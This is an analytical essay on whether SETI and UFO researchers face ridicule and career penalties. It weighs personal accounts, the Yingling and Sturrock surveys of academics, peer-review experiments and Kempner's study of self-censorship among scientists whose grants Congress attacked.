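In 2005 the psychologist Albert Harrison warned SETI researchers, especially those early in their careers, to "be prepared . . . to risk ridicule . . . and public censure". Kathleen Toerpe, a social scientist who studies how society might respond to alien life, quoted the warning on Centauri Dreams and added that every serious SETI researcher had probably faced giggles. Harrison's advice is good evidence that people who knew the field expected ridicule. It does not show how many researchers were harmed by ridicule, and such a warning may itself discourage newcomers.

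Toerpe had heard giggles herself when she gave public talks, including talks about the Curiosity rover on Mars and the planets found by the Kepler space telescope. NASA paid for both missions, so topics that draw laughter can still get funding. It may matter a great deal who is laughing, since members of the public don't vote on grants.

The scientists Undark interviewed disagreed about how much hostility there was. Don Donderi, the McGill psychologist, said that many academics "won't touch it with a 10-foot pole" but that tenure had left him "pretty insulated". After his department refused his seminar, he taught a non-credit course on UFOs in the university's continuing education program.

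In a 2018 conference paper, Silvano Colombano, a physicist at NASA, wrote that scientists generally avoided the subject of extraterrestrial intelligence and so had left assumptions about it unexamined, such as the belief that aliens would use radio. He also wanted colleagues to question the assumption that UFOs have never visited Earth. Working for NASA did not stop him from publishing these views.

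Richard Bower, a cosmologist at Durham University in England, simulates possible parallel universes on a computer. Nobody can visit another universe either, but he said he had never had any trouble over his work and was "really surprised" that people who study aliens did. Still, he thought scientists learn something from a good experiment whatever the result, but are left with nothing if a search finds no aliens. He might therefore have marked down a SETI proposal even though he had no wish to mock the field.

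Siemion described a much heavier loss, telling Motherboard's *What Alien Hunters Can Buy With $100 Million* that after the 1993 cancellation "Everyone lost their jobs" and people could not stay in the field. He earned his doctorate 19 years after the cancellation, so he was probably repeating what older colleagues had told him. "Everyone" is too strong, since Jill Tarter and others continued at the SETI Institute with private money. But many did lose their jobs, and this is the clearest case of punishment in any of the accounts. The punishment came from a vote in Congress rather than from colleagues who thought less of them.

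### Students and supervisors at Penn State

Sheikh had not planned to look for aliens. She told Eos that she was looking for a new research mentor when she read on Reddit that someone was giving $100 million to SETI and that the scientist in charge was at Berkeley. Her mentor put her in touch with him. Her story fits the view that funding draws people into the field, and any jokes she had heard about the subject did not stop her from joining a paid project. She said that SETI needed people at every career stage, because a field of senior and retired professors would not last.

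Wright came to SETI from the study of planets around other stars. A colleague, Tabetha Boyajian, showed him data on a star that sometimes dimmed by more than 20 percent, and he mentioned to a reporter that a huge alien structure could cause such dimming. The story went viral, and Scientific American describes him as becoming "famous—or notorious" for SETI after doing only a little of it. He decided to use the attention. He later founded a center with his dean's support, and the university's president joined its advisory board.

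The obstacles Wright and Sheikh describe are mostly about money and training. Wright told Penn State that the way SETI trains scientists was "broken" because the government did not pay for it, and that only "a couple dozen" people in the world had any training. He also meets people who tell him there is nothing out there and he is wasting his time. He treats this as a disagreement about whether the search is worthwhile, and answers that he will measure how rare extraterrestrial civilizations must be.

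A small field can even give beginners chances that are rare in a crowded one. Making a new contribution to a field usually takes a doctorate, but Wright asked the students in his first course to make one to SETI in a single semester, because so many easy problems were still open. One student compiled the bibliography of the field. Several others planned about six hours of observations with the Green Bank telescope to look for signals from a dozen stars with planets.

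People still laugh about Wright's subject. When he asked local residents in 2025 what they pictured when he spoke of extraterrestrial life, one chuckled and said "Little green men." But the threat to his grant came from cuts to NASA as a whole, which also affected scientists in fields that aren't ridiculed. Penn State is also an unusually sheltered place to do SETI, and students at a university without a SETI center might report different experiences.

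### Villarroel's mixed case

In *My Personal Journey Through the Unknown*, the astronomer Beatriz Villarroel describes losing a conference talk, giving up an application to the SETI Institute and having trouble with journals, all within a few years. She searches old photographs of the sky for stars that have since vanished. In a photograph from the Palomar Observatory in California, dated April 12, 1950, she found nine points of light that appeared and disappeared within a 50-minute exposure. She and her coauthors published the finding in 2021 and suggested that the lights might be sunlight flashing off artificial objects in orbit, although the photograph predates Sputnik, the first satellite launched by humans, by seven years.

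The second author was Geoffrey Marcy, a pioneer in discovering planets around other stars. The US National Academy of Sciences had expelled Marcy shortly before the paper appeared, after complaints of sexual harassment. On June 13, 2021, the organizers of a SETI workshop at Penn State told Villarroel that she could attend but no longer give her talk, because her coauthor had violated professional codes of conduct. Villarroel objected that her summary of the talk had not mentioned the paper. In 2022 the SETI Institute told her that if she became an affiliate, it would not submit proposals or promote papers that included Marcy, and she withdrew her application.

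None of this shows that people ridiculed Villarroel's subject. SETI researchers ran the workshop, and the reason they gave her would have applied equally to a talk about ordinary stars. The episode resembles what Goffman called a courtesy stigma, since Villarroel suffered for her connection to a colleague, but the discredit came from that colleague's conduct and had nothing to do with UFOs. Villarroel and the organizers disagree about whether it was fair to withdraw the talk.

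Villarroel blames the stigma of UFOs for the trouble she had with a different paper, in which she looked for several flashes in a straight line, a pattern that an object in orbit might produce. She reports two promising examples, one with a 3 in 1,000 probability of arising by chance and another, from July 27, 1952, with a probability of 1 in 10,000. That date fell during a famous series of UFO sightings over Washington. She says many journals are "terrified" of the subject and an editor may reject such a paper within five minutes. She quotes the email that canceled her talk but none of the journals' letters, so her evidence for the editors' reasons is much weaker.

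An editor could also have doubted the statistics. If a team checks 1,000 places, it has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one coincidence with a probability of 3 in 1,000, and about a 10 percent chance of finding one with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Unless the calculations already allowed for the number of places searched, the first example would be unremarkable and the second only mildly surprising. *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society*, a leading journal, later published her team's paper on three more points of light that vanished within 50 minutes, so journals did not refuse all work of this kind. An editor who accepts a paper on a strange observation but rejects one on alien probes may be afraid of the topic of UFOs, or may think the rejected paper claims too much.

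Villarroel's career continued. She won an international prize for young women in science in 2022, became an assistant professor in Stockholm and found support for a network of telescopes to look for alien objects near Earth. But she left the SETI community's mailing lists and turned to UFO research. By her own account, the quarrel over Marcy had much more to do with this than ridicule did. Someone counting departures from SETI would include hers and might easily attribute it to ridicule.

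### The dispute over Avi Loeb

The Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb has made the boldest claims about punishment. In his book *Extraterrestrial*, published in early 2021, he argued that the interstellar object 'Oumuamua might be artificial and complained that science was too conservative about alien life. That February, after he gave a public talk online, Tarter told him she was annoyed that he would "throw the entire scientific culture under the bus". She and others had spent decades building instruments to look for anomalies. She said they demanded extraordinary evidence to set themselves apart from the pseudoscience around UFOs.

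Loeb replied that SETI needed a thousand times more money, and that anyone who suggested a technosignature was "being bullied and ridiculed". Tarter began to say, "I don't feel bullied", but Loeb interrupted. The transcript comes from a Big Think writer who was not a neutral witness, since he believed he was the unnamed "blogger" Loeb went on to attack. Loeb later apologized to Tarter for answering too quickly, and repeated that his criticism was about federal funding. Tarter already agreed with him about funding, and said she had been asking for more for 40 years, but they disagreed about whether astronomers mistreat people who raise the possibility of aliens.

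Loeb's charge of bullying is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark to Undark that almost all his colleagues had liked the 'Oumuamua paper. He may have met more hostility after his book came out, but that hostility would have followed his attacks on other astronomers as well as his theory.

Loeb's critics say they object to weak evidence. The astrophysicist Caleb Scharf, who directed astrobiology at Columbia University, replied to him in *The Alien-Haunted World* (Nautilus, 2021). Scharf wrote that astronomers had long expected pieces of rock and ice from other planetary systems to pass through ours. 'Oumuamua was oddly long and sped up slightly as it moved away from the Sun, but known processes could explain both, and it might have been a chunk of frozen nitrogen from a world like Pluto. Scharf admitted that some scientists were conservative about alien life, but he thought they had reason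 to be after the supposed fossils in a Martian meteorite and a claim about microbes that used arsenic had both ended in disappointment.

Big Think also printed comments from astronomers about Loeb's exchange with Tarter. Most discussed evidence or manners, but one mocked him as a "petulant man-child" and another accused him of delusion. The scorn was more for his behavior than for SETI, which several of the astronomers praised. The writer withheld their names to protect them from professional retaliation. If that fear was justified, people could also face retaliation for criticizing a powerful advocate of the search.

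Wright had also suggested that aliens might explain a strange observation, and in his case too a natural explanation, dust around the star, came to look more likely. Yet the same article that attacked Loeb called Wright "a pioneer" of the idea. This critic, at least, objected to Loeb because he kept insisting on aliens and accused those who disagreed of cowardice, not because he raised the possibility.

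In 2025, Loeb and his coauthors returned to the argument, writing that the exclusion of SETI from public funding "represents institutional bias rather than scientific limitation". They proposed that hypotheses need enough funding to collect the evidence that would test them. It is unreasonable to demand evidence while refusing to pay anyone to look for it, but advocates of any untested idea could make the same argument, and a funding agency has to choose which ideas to support. Loeb and his coauthors also wrote that no funded mission existed to intercept or closely study interstellar objects, but Scharf had pointed out four years earlier that the European Space Agency was developing Comet Interceptor, which could chase one.

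### Who is missing from the testimony

Nearly all these witnesses had something to gain from their accounts. Wright, Tarter and Loeb wanted more money for SETI, and Penn State was publicizing its own researchers. People whose grant applications or papers are rejected may also find it less painful to blame prejudice than the quality of their work. They seldom see the reviewers' private discussions, so they may be honestly mistaken. Conversely, a scientist who says she has never felt bullied may have forgotten old slights, or may not want to frighten students away.

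Journalists also tend to interview people who are still in the field, so anyone whom ridicule drove out in 1995 is unlikely to appear in an article about SETI today. When Congress canceled NASA's search, the agency expected about 50 scientists to lose their jobs. Interviews with those who never returned would be more informative than another interview with Tarter or Loeb. They would not necessarily complain of ridicule, since some may have left for better pay in industry, where the skills needed to build a sensitive receiver are useful.

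The five doctorates on Wright's list are too few to fill this gap. Three of the five recipients were no longer astronomers by 2019. But if 60 percent of scientists with similar training normally stayed in astronomy, two or fewer out of five would remain about a third of the time by chance alone.

People who never started a career in SETI are the hardest to find. A student who heard a joke about little green men and chose to study galaxies instead would not appear in any count of SETI doctorates. Personal accounts could miss her too, because she might not remember the joke.

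## What surveys of professors show about research on UFOs

A survey can reach professors who were curious about a ridiculed subject but never worked on it. Interviews with researchers in the field tend to miss these people. In 2022 the social scientist Marissa Yingling, the historian Charlton Yingling and the education researcher Bethany Bell sent a questionnaire about UFOs, or UAP, to 39,984 professors at 144 American research universities. The professors worked in 14 disciplines, from physics to art and design, and all had tenure (a permanent post) or jobs that could lead to it.

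The publisher's press release, in Scimex's *Is it time for scientists to look closer at mysterious things*, reports 1,460 respondents, a response rate of about 4 percent. The University of Virginia's *UFO Survey Finds 19% of Academics Say They’ve Had Strange Sightings* (2023) reports 1,549, perhaps because it includes incomplete replies. Bell told the university, where she teaches, that she joined the project partly to help bring a "taboo" topic into academic life, so the team was not neutral about whether professors should study UFOs.

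### Interest in doing research

About 36 percent of the respondents (524 people) had some interest in doing research on UAP, but only 4 percent had done any. Fifty-five percent said they would be more likely to do it if they could get funding, and 43 percent said they would be if a reputable scholar in their discipline did. Most (64 percent) thought it very important or essential for academics to be involved in UAP research.

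Darrell Evans, who studies UAP himself, argues in Live Science's *The government is very serious about UFOs* that fear explains part of the gap between professors' interest in UFOs and their research on them. He writes that professors worried about losing funding, being ridiculed or having their careers quietly derailed, and that some had heard warnings to "be careful". These answers are evidence of fear, but the gap alone is not, because professors are interested in many subjects they never study, and the offer of a grant would make most of them more likely to work on almost any subject. Asking professors the same questions about an obscure but respectable subject, such as ball lightning, would show how much of the gap is specific to UFOs.

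The 43 percent who would follow a reputable scholar into UFO research are better evidence that reputation matters, because one scholar's example brings no money to anyone else. But some of these professors may have meant that a good scientist's interest would persuade them there was something worth finding.

### The 19 percent who reported sightings

Newspapers paid most attention to a different result. The survey asked whether "you or anyone close to you" had ever observed something that might fit the government's definition of a UAP. About 19 percent (276 people) answered yes and another 9 percent answered maybe. The Daily Beast's *One in Five Academics Report Seeing a UFO, Survey Says* treated the 19 percent as academics who had seen a UFO themselves, and Evans made the same mistake.

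Counting sightings by friends and relatives can greatly increase the share of respondents who report one. Suppose 2 percent of people have seen something in the sky they could not identify, and each respondent thought of ten close friends and relatives as well as themselves. The chance that at least one of those eleven people had such a sighting is 1 − 0.98^11, or about 20 percent. The survey's figure is therefore consistent with sightings being rare.

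A sighting only had to involve an object of unknown origin to the person who saw it, so reporting one was not a claim about aliens. Asked for the most likely explanation of UAP, 39 percent of respondents did not know, 21 percent chose natural events and 13 percent chose "devices of unknown intelligence". One respondent, who reported two sightings, had stopped telling people because they "thought I was crazy or lying", according to The Register's *Nearly 1 in 5 academics admit close encounters of the anomalous kind*. This is a firsthand account of ridicule for reporting a sighting, not for doing research.

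### The 96 percent who did not answer

Smith, in *Scientists Are As Bewildered About Unidentified Aerial Phenomena*, suggests that professors already interested in UAP were more likely to answer, while skeptics opted out. This is probably right, and the effect could be large. Suppose 10 percent of the professors who received the questionnaire were interested in doing UAP research, and 13 percent of them replied, compared with 2.6 percent of the others. The overall response rate would be about 3.6 percent, and about 36 percent of respondents would be interested, as the survey found. At the extreme, if nobody who ignored the survey was interested, the true share among all recipients would be 1.3 percent.

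However, a low response rate distorts the results only if people's reasons for not answering are related to their opinions. Many professors seem to have taken the email for spam. Fourteen wrote to ask whether it was, and one feared that someone was using the researchers' names in a scam. Professors who deleted the email without reading it could have held any view of UFOs, but those who deleted it after seeing the subject may have differed from those who answered, and the survey cannot show how many did this. At least one professor who read the email called it "insulting", and another replied "Tenure might be tricky for you – good luck."

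The survey probably attracted professors who were curious about UFOs more than those convinced that UFOs are alien. Smith compares the 13 percent who chose devices of unknown intelligence with a 2021 Gallup poll in which 41 percent of American adults thought that at least some UFOs were alien craft. The questions were different, however, because a person can think that a few UFOs are alien and still consider natural events the likeliest explanation for most.

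### Voting against a colleague

Most of the SETI and UFO researchers who describe the giggle factor fear punishment or think they have suffered it. A 2024 follow-up to the Yingling survey asked professors about punishing someone else, and roughly 28 percent said they might vote against a colleague's tenure case because of research on UAP. Evans reports that they might do so even when they thought the subject deserved study. His 28 percent figure needs some caution because he misdescribes the sightings and puts the share of professors who had done UAP research at under 1 percent, while the publisher gives 4 percent.

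A minority of that size could affect most candidates. If each member of a seven-person tenure committee has a 28 percent chance of being a possible objector, the chance that the committee has none is 0.72 to the seventh power, or about 10 percent, so about 90 percent of such committees would have at least one.

The risk is much lower if refusing tenure takes a majority. Under the same assumptions, only about 10 percent of committees would contain four or more possible objectors. How much the 28 percent matters therefore depends on whether a single determined opponent can sway the rest, which varies between universities and cases.

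These numbers illustrate how a minority can matter and do not estimate anyone's chance of losing tenure. A professor who "might" vote against a colleague may never do so, especially after reading the colleague's work. If half of the 28 percent would object, about 65 percent of committees would have at least one objector, and about 1 percent would have a majority of objectors. The calculation also assumes that members are picked at random. Members of one department tend to share opinions, so more committees than calculated would probably have no objectors, and more would have several.

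The respondents are also unrepresentative, which could bias the results in either direction. The true share of possible objectors would be about 44 percent if professors hostile to UFO research were half as likely as others to answer, and about 16 percent if they were twice as likely, perhaps because the subject annoyed them. If skeptics stayed away, as Smith argues, the higher figure is more plausible, and the survey overstated both professors' interest in UFOs and their tolerance of colleagues who study them.

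The 28 percent figure also does not distinguish ridicule from doubt. A professor asked about "UAP research" has to imagine what it involves, and may object if they picture a book about alien abductions but not if they picture a network of calibrated cameras. Some may think the subject is worth studying but too unlikely to produce results for a young scientist to risk a career on it. Others may expect their colleagues to object, and may overestimate how many would.

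A better survey would describe the same candidate to everyone, with the same publications and grants, and change only the research subject. It would also ask about other risky subjects. If 25 percent of professors might vote against a colleague for any unfashionable research, studying UFOs would be little riskier than studying other unfashionable subjects.

### What astronomers thought in 1977

Peter Sturrock, an astrophysicist at Stanford University, had much more success with a similar survey. In his *Report on a Survey of the Membership of the American Astronomical Society*, he asked whether scientific journals published almost nothing about UFOs because scientists had no views on the subject or because they thought it insignificant. *Physics Today*, the magazine of the American Institute of Physics, summarized the results in May 1977. Sturrock had mailed 2,611 questionnaires and received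 1,356 back.

When Peter Sturrock asked members of the American Astronomical Society whether the UFO problem deserved scientific study, 23 percent of those who replied answered "certainly", 30 percent "probably", 27 percent "possibly", 17 percent "probably not" and 3 percent "certainly not". Sixty-two astronomers had seen, or recorded with an instrument, something they could not identify and thought might be related to UFOs.

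| | Sturrock (published 1977) | Yingling, Yingling and Bell (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | Members of the American Astronomical Society | Professors in 14 disciplines |
| Response rate | 52 percent | 4 percent |
| Reported sightings | 4.6 percent, their own | 19 percent, their own or those of people close to them |
| Support for research | 53 percent thought UFOs certainly or probably deserved study | 37 percent thought more research very important or essential |
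| Lowest possible support among everyone contacted | About 28 percent | About 1 percent |

Even if everyone who did not answer would have opposed research, as the last row assumes, more than a quarter of the astronomers Sturrock contacted thought UFOs certainly or probably deserved study. His survey is therefore much stronger evidence of private sympathy than the newer one, although it covers only one discipline and is almost 50 years old.

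Only 34 of the astronomers replied anonymously. The other 97 percent gave their names when they told a Stanford professor what they thought about UFOs, so they either had little fear of the subject or trusted him to be discreet. Telling a sympathetic colleague is much safer than publishing, though. According to HuffPost, J. Allen Hynek, an astronomer who advised the Air Force on UFOs, had earlier interviewed more than 40 astronomers and found five who had made sightings. One had seen two lights moving side by side, too fast for an airplane and too slow for a meteor, and had not reported them.

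Sturrock's survey did not appear in a journal until 1994, when it was published in the *Journal of Scientific Exploration*, which HuffPost calls peer-reviewed but "decidedly non-mainstream". The delay may reflect stigma, but an opinion survey is also an odd submission for an astronomy journal, and it is unclear how hard Sturrock tried to publish it elsewhere.

The sympathy that Sturrock's respondents expressed in 1977 did not lead to much research. Studying UFOs would have taken them far more time than answering a survey, and perhaps lost them grants. Fear of ridicule could explain why so few went further, but so could a lack of money or the poor quality of the reports. Since 1977, the French space agency has run a unit that investigates sightings, and Evans writes that only 2 to 3 percent of its roughly 5,300 archived cases remain unexplained. An astronomer could reasonably conclude from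 those results that the subject was legitimate but unrewarding.

### Interviews with professors who study UFOs

The preprint *UFOs in the Academy* is based on interviews with tenure-track professors and scientists at private research organizations, all of whom had studied UAP openly. They worked in the physical sciences, social sciences and humanities. The interviews covered the stigma they had met, how it had developed and persisted, and whether their colleagues' reactions had changed. Interviews can show how hostility reaches people, but they cannot show what share of professors are hostile.

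The study applies Gieryn's idea of boundary-work and divides it into two kinds. Academics do explicit boundary-work when they say that UFO research is not legitimate science. Implicit boundary-work happens through the media, the government and ordinary socialization, as when a student learns from films and jokes that UFOs are not a serious subject. The implicit kind could explain why a professor avoids UFOs even if no colleague has criticized the subject in front of her. It is also harder to prove, because almost any silence about UFOs could be attributed to it, even that of someone who finds them boring.

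The interviews covered people who study UAP openly. They are the most likely to have met hostility, because their colleagues know about their work. But like the personal accounts from SETI, the interviews leave out anyone who gave up the subject. Participants may also mistake doubt about their work for stigma, as Villarroel may have done when her papers were rejected.

### The government's files

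In February 2026 President Donald Trump told federal agencies to begin releasing their files on UAP. The first batch appeared on May 8. By August there had been four, with more than 450 reports (Kluger, 2026, *America Is Finally Taking Extraterrestrials Seriously*). The eighth was released on November 20 and more will follow, according to *Pentagon Publishes Eighth Release of Declassified UFO Files on WAR.GOV/UFO* (Newsroom America, 2026). That batch included a 1952 CIA report on flying saucer sightings and a video of an object near a US Navy vessel in the Middle East (Richardson, 2026, *Pentagon releases eighth batch of declassified UFO files*).

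The files give professors more material, but much of it is the kind of evidence that first made scientists doubtful. Kluger describes a report from Minnesota in August 1948, when two brothers aged 8 and 10 said that a gray disk two feet across had landed in their yard, whistled like a teakettle and flown off between the telephone wires. An FBI agent found a dent in the ground, but scientists can learn little more about the object now. Mike Gold, who served on a NASA panel on UAP in 2022 and 2023, defended the releases in an interview for *This is unprecedented* (David, 2026), but the article also notes disappointment at what the files contain.

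The White House also set up a UAP Science Advisory Council led by the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb. Kovac (2026), in *The White House goes all in on aliens*, reports that the council has no budget beyond some travel expenses and no access to classified material, so it will work from archives such as the released files. Its members include the well-known skeptic Michael Shermer, who expects explanations such as aliens and time travelers to fail. Loeb hopes to publish in peer-reviewed journals, but persuading other scientists is only a secondary goal.

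The 2022 survey gives some reason to expect that the files and the council will change little. Professors most often said that funding would make them more likely to study UAP, and neither provides any. The next most common answer was a reputable scholar in their discipline doing so. Loeb is a senior astronomer, but Binkley (2026) calls him "polarizing" in *Harvard professor with polarizing alien theories*, and Loeb said the work was fun "as long as you don't pay too much attention to the critics". Astronomers who already disliked his claims may be less inclined to study UFOs because he leads the council.

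Evans wrote in 2026 that no major university had a research center for UAP, no federal science agency offered competitive grants for the subject, and no doctoral program trained students in it. He blames stigma, but universities rarely build a center or a doctoral program around a subject that brings in no grants. He also calls the gap unique to the United States, but his few examples do not show that European universities in general treat the subject differently. He names one German university, Würzburg, which formally recognized UAP as a subject of research in 2022, and researchers in Sweden who have published on it.

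Politicians can now discuss UFOs more openly than they could discuss SETI in 1993, but they still expect some mockery. At a forum in a Senate office building in June, André Carson, a Black and Muslim congressman from Indiana, imagined people responding to him with "and now you want to talk about UAPs?" Several other members of Congress from both parties also attended. Members of Congress only have to satisfy voters, many of whom are curious about UFOs, while a young professor has to satisfy a committee of specialists.

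Aliens' *Pennsylvania College to Offer Three-Credit UFO Course* (2026) reports that Elizabethtown College will run an online course on UAP from January to April 2027. The course shows that a college will give credit for the subject, but both instructors helped found an organization that studies UAP, so it doesn't show that professors who used to avoid the subject are taking it up. Better evidence of that would be a research university giving tenure to someone whose main work was on UFOs, or a repeat of the 2022 survey in which more professors had started such research.

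## What experiments and other ridiculed research show

No published experiment appears to have tested the giggle factor directly, by comparing reviewers' scores for the same proposal with and without a mention of aliens or science fiction. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, revised in January 2026, Boudreau counted 52 published studies that changed something in the real peer review of journals, conferences or funding agencies. The review sorts them by what the experimenters changed, such as the submission, the author's name or the choice of reviewers, and has no category for a research topic's reputation.

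Such an experiment is hard to design for SETI, because removing the aliens from a proposal usually removes its purpose too. Reviewers might then prefer the neutral version because its question is more likely to have an answer. Researchers could avoid this by changing only the name, from "SETI" to "technosignatures". The experiment would be easier to design for AI risk, because the same study of whether a model answers honestly could help make a product more reliable or help prevent a catastrophe.

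### A fake paper about homeopathy

The nearest experiment on association comes from medicine, and Geoff Watts described it in Times Higher Education. Edzard Ernst, Karl Resch and John Garrow invented a trial of an appetite suppressant, with sound methods, and wrote two versions of a short report on it. The treatment was an orthodox drug, hydroxycitrate, in one version and homeopathic sulfur in the other. (Homeopaths dilute their remedies so heavily that often none of the original substance is left.) Garrow edited a nutrition journal, so the team sent the report to reviewers on its notepaper, as if it were a real submission. Each version went to half of the reviewers.

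Reviewers gave the homeopathic version a significantly lower score for overall importance. Their scores for eight separate features, including the methods and the discussion, did not differ significantly. It seemed to Watts that reviewers had found no specific faults and had followed an instinctive dislike. Garrow was surprised that the difference was so small. He thought a sound trial of an unconventional treatment had a good chance of publication, and that journals published few such trials because few people ran them.

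In *Biased Reviewers?*, a letter to *The Scientist*, Green objected that Ernst had not considered whether there was any scientific reason to use the treatment against obesity. Such doubt can be rational even when two papers describe identical methods. Suppose a trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 percent chance of finding an effect that isn't there. If a reviewer thought beforehand that the ordinary drug had a 50 percent chance of working, a positive result would raise her estimate to 94 percent. If she gave the homeopathic remedy a 1 percent chance, the same result would raise her estimate only to 14 percent.

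However, the lowest point on the importance scale was "trivial even if true", which implied that reviewers should rate importance as if the result were true. A homeopathic remedy that worked would surprise scientists far more than another diet drug, so reviewers who took the wording literally should have given the remedy the higher score. Some probably rated the paper as a whole instead. The experiment therefore comes close to showing that reviewers disliked the subject, but it doesn't fully separate dislike from doubt. Doubt should harm SETI less than it harms homeopathy, because no known physics rules out radio transmitters near other stars.

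Dislike of a conclusion may also make reviewers look harder for faults. In 1977 the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 reviewers versions of one paper with the same methods but different results, and 67 replied. About 71 percent of reviewers noticed a contradiction he had planted in the paper when the results went against its hypothesis, but only 31 percent did when the results supported it. Boudreau warns that Mahoney split the reviewers into five small groups, so chance differences between the groups could have affected the results. If the effect is real, reviewers could accurately criticize technical faults in a SETI proposal that they would have missed in a more respectable one.

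### Telling people what experts believe

One experiment does concern aliens, but it tested people's beliefs, not how they judge scientists. For *Surveys on the Existence of Extraterrestrial Intelligent Life*, Eldadi, Tenenbaum and Loeb (2025) asked 6,114 people, most of them graduates with a strong interest in science, whether intelligent aliens exist. Ninety-five percent thought they probably or definitely did, but only 49 percent thought the people closest to them believed it too. The paper calls this a "cosmic closet" and treats it as a case of pluralistic ignorance.

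Despite the gap, many respondents may have judged their friends correctly. The friends did not take the survey, and they may well be less keen on aliens than the respondents were. In polls that the paper cites, 65 percent of Americans guessed that there was intelligent life on other planets, and 47 percent of people across 24 countries believed in alien civilizations.

Eldadi and colleagues then told the respondents the 58.2 percent figure from the survey of astrobiologists. Among the 5,106 who later identified the figure correctly, the share who thought their friends believed in aliens rose from 48 to 53 percent. Part of this small increase could come from respondents answering the same question twice.

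### Do reviewers mark down novel proposals?

SETI proposals might be denied funding simply because they are unusual. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied 150 short proposals on hormone-related diseases submitted to a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers and randomly assigned each 15 proposals, without the applicants' names, to score from 1 to 10 for likely impact, which produced 2,130 scores.

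A librarian labeled each proposal with standard medical keywords. To measure novelty, the experimenters calculated what fraction of each proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of medical papers, and ranked the proposals by that fraction. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs (12 × 11 ÷ 2), so if 6 were new, the fraction would be about 9 percent.

The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.67 points lower than the least novel, with a standard error of 0.64. This difference is large, about equal to the standard deviation of all the scores (2.6). Most of it came from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among less novel proposals, those with slightly more novelty tended to score higher.

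The estimate is less secure than the number of scores suggests. It uses only 689 of them, all for proposals from within the university, which submitted 72. The experimenters could assign reviewers at random, but they could not randomly vary how novel a proposal was. They adjusted for the topic, the length of the proposal and the applicant's publications, among other things, but could not rule out that very novel proposals are less likely to succeed on average.

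The random assignment gives stronger evidence about the effect of expertise. Reviewers whose work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest away, probably because they saw more of its faults. This suggests that SETI specialists would not necessarily give SETI proposals higher scores than other reviewers would.

Other research on novelty is mixed. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) summarizes several earlier studies and reports that grant reviewers tend to penalize novel or risky work. *The effect of novelty on the future impact of scientific grants* (2019) found that novel projects that won grants later drew more citations. That could happen if reviewers held novel proposals to a higher standard and funded only the best, so it does not show that the rejected ones were good. *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and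 Peer Reviewers* (2026), however, cites research suggesting that reviewers of papers value innovation highly.

Even a modest penalty can matter when funding is scarce. According to Boudreau and colleagues, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, funds fewer than one in six applications. If scores follow a bell curve and the top sixth are funded, marking down a typical proposal by half a standard deviation would cut its chance of success from 17 percent to 7 percent.

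The novelty penalty probably explains little about traditional SETI, however. Astronomers have written about radio searches since 1959, so a new proposal for one would contain few new keyword pairs. The penalty would be larger for the first proposal to look for alien air pollution, yet in 2017 NASA accepted non-radio proposals while still refusing radio searches. AI risk research that tests existing models by standard methods would also avoid most of the penalty.

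### Scientists whose grants Congress attacked

In *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) measured what scientists did after politicians attacked their work. In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican representative from Pennsylvania, proposed an amendment to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behavior. "Who thinks up this stuff?" he asked. The amendment failed by two votes. That October a congressional staffer accidentally sent NIH a list of 157 researchers, which a conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had written. NIH reviewed the grants and defended them all, and nobody lost funding.

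Two to three years later, Kempner interviewed 30 of the scientists and sent a survey to all 162 involved, and 82 answered. Of those, 51 percent had removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and summaries of later NIH applications, often on the advice of NIH staff. One now described a study of sex workers as a study of "women at risk".

About a quarter went further. Seventeen percent dropped studies or chose not to renew them, and 7 percent redesigned studies to seem less sensitive, for example by studying married heterosexual couples instead of single people from sexual minorities. (Kempner's abstract says that a quarter eliminated whole topics, a figure that seems to include those who only redesigned their studies.) Four of the 82 made larger changes because of the controversy: two took research jobs with guaranteed salaries, one moved abroad, and one left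 academic research.

Even if none of the scientists who ignored the survey had changed anything, about 26 percent of the whole group still removed words and about 2.5 percent changed careers. But the scientists were explaining their own behavior, and the study had no comparison group. Some might have changed topics anyway, and Kempner accepts that the study cannot prove the controversy was the cause. Not all of the scientists retreated. Almost half felt some pride at being on the list, and all but eight had already applied to NIH again.

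The study is good evidence that fear can change research even when no one is punished. Toomey's question resembles the jokes of Proxmire and Bryan, although much of the hostility to sex research came from moral objections. SETI scientists had more to fear, because Congress took away their funding. Their switch to the term "technosignatures" fits the most common response in Kempner's survey. The small number of career changes suggests that criticism alone seldom drives out established scientists, but the survey did not cover students, who have less to lose by choosing another subject. AI risk researchers whose salaries come from companies or private donors have less reason to avoid words that Congress might object to.

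When applicants avoid certain words, the damage is also harder to measure. Kempner could not reliably search NIH's database for a drop in sex research grants because applicants had removed the words she would have searched for. A count of grants that mention SETI is unreliable for the same reason.

### What psychology professors fear and what they would do

Scientists who hide or abandon their work may be overestimating how harshly colleagues would treat them. The survey in *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues, 2024) allows a rough check. Of the 4,603 professors invited, 470 answered. They rated, from 0 to 100, how much at risk they would feel if they openly shared their views on ten controversial claims, most of them about sex, race or politics. They also rated how strongly they would support various actions against a scholar who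 gave a genetic or evolutionary explanation for differences in achievement between races or sexes. The table gives average ratings, not percentages of professors.

| Consequence | Risk professors felt | Support for doing it to a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks or shaming on social media | 64 | 11 |
| Ostracism | 55 | 15 |
| Insulting labels | 53 | 10 |
| Career damage (for support: refusing to hire or promote) | 45 | 15 |
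| Harm to students and coauthors or colleagues by association | 41 | 5 |
| Being fired | 18 | 6 |

The two columns measure different things, so the gap does not prove that professors misjudge their colleagues. Attacks on social media, for example, may come from students or strangers. An average of 15 could mean that everyone slightly supported ostracism or that a few people strongly supported it. Clark and colleagues leave open whether professors misjudge their colleagues or are reacting to a small hostile minority. Professors who would punish a colleague may also have been unwilling to admit it, even anonymously.

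Professors moderately feared that their students and colleagues would be stigmatized by association, but hardly anyone supported such stigma. Low support does not show that it is rare, because a hiring committee can be wary of a candidate's supervisor without intending to punish anyone.

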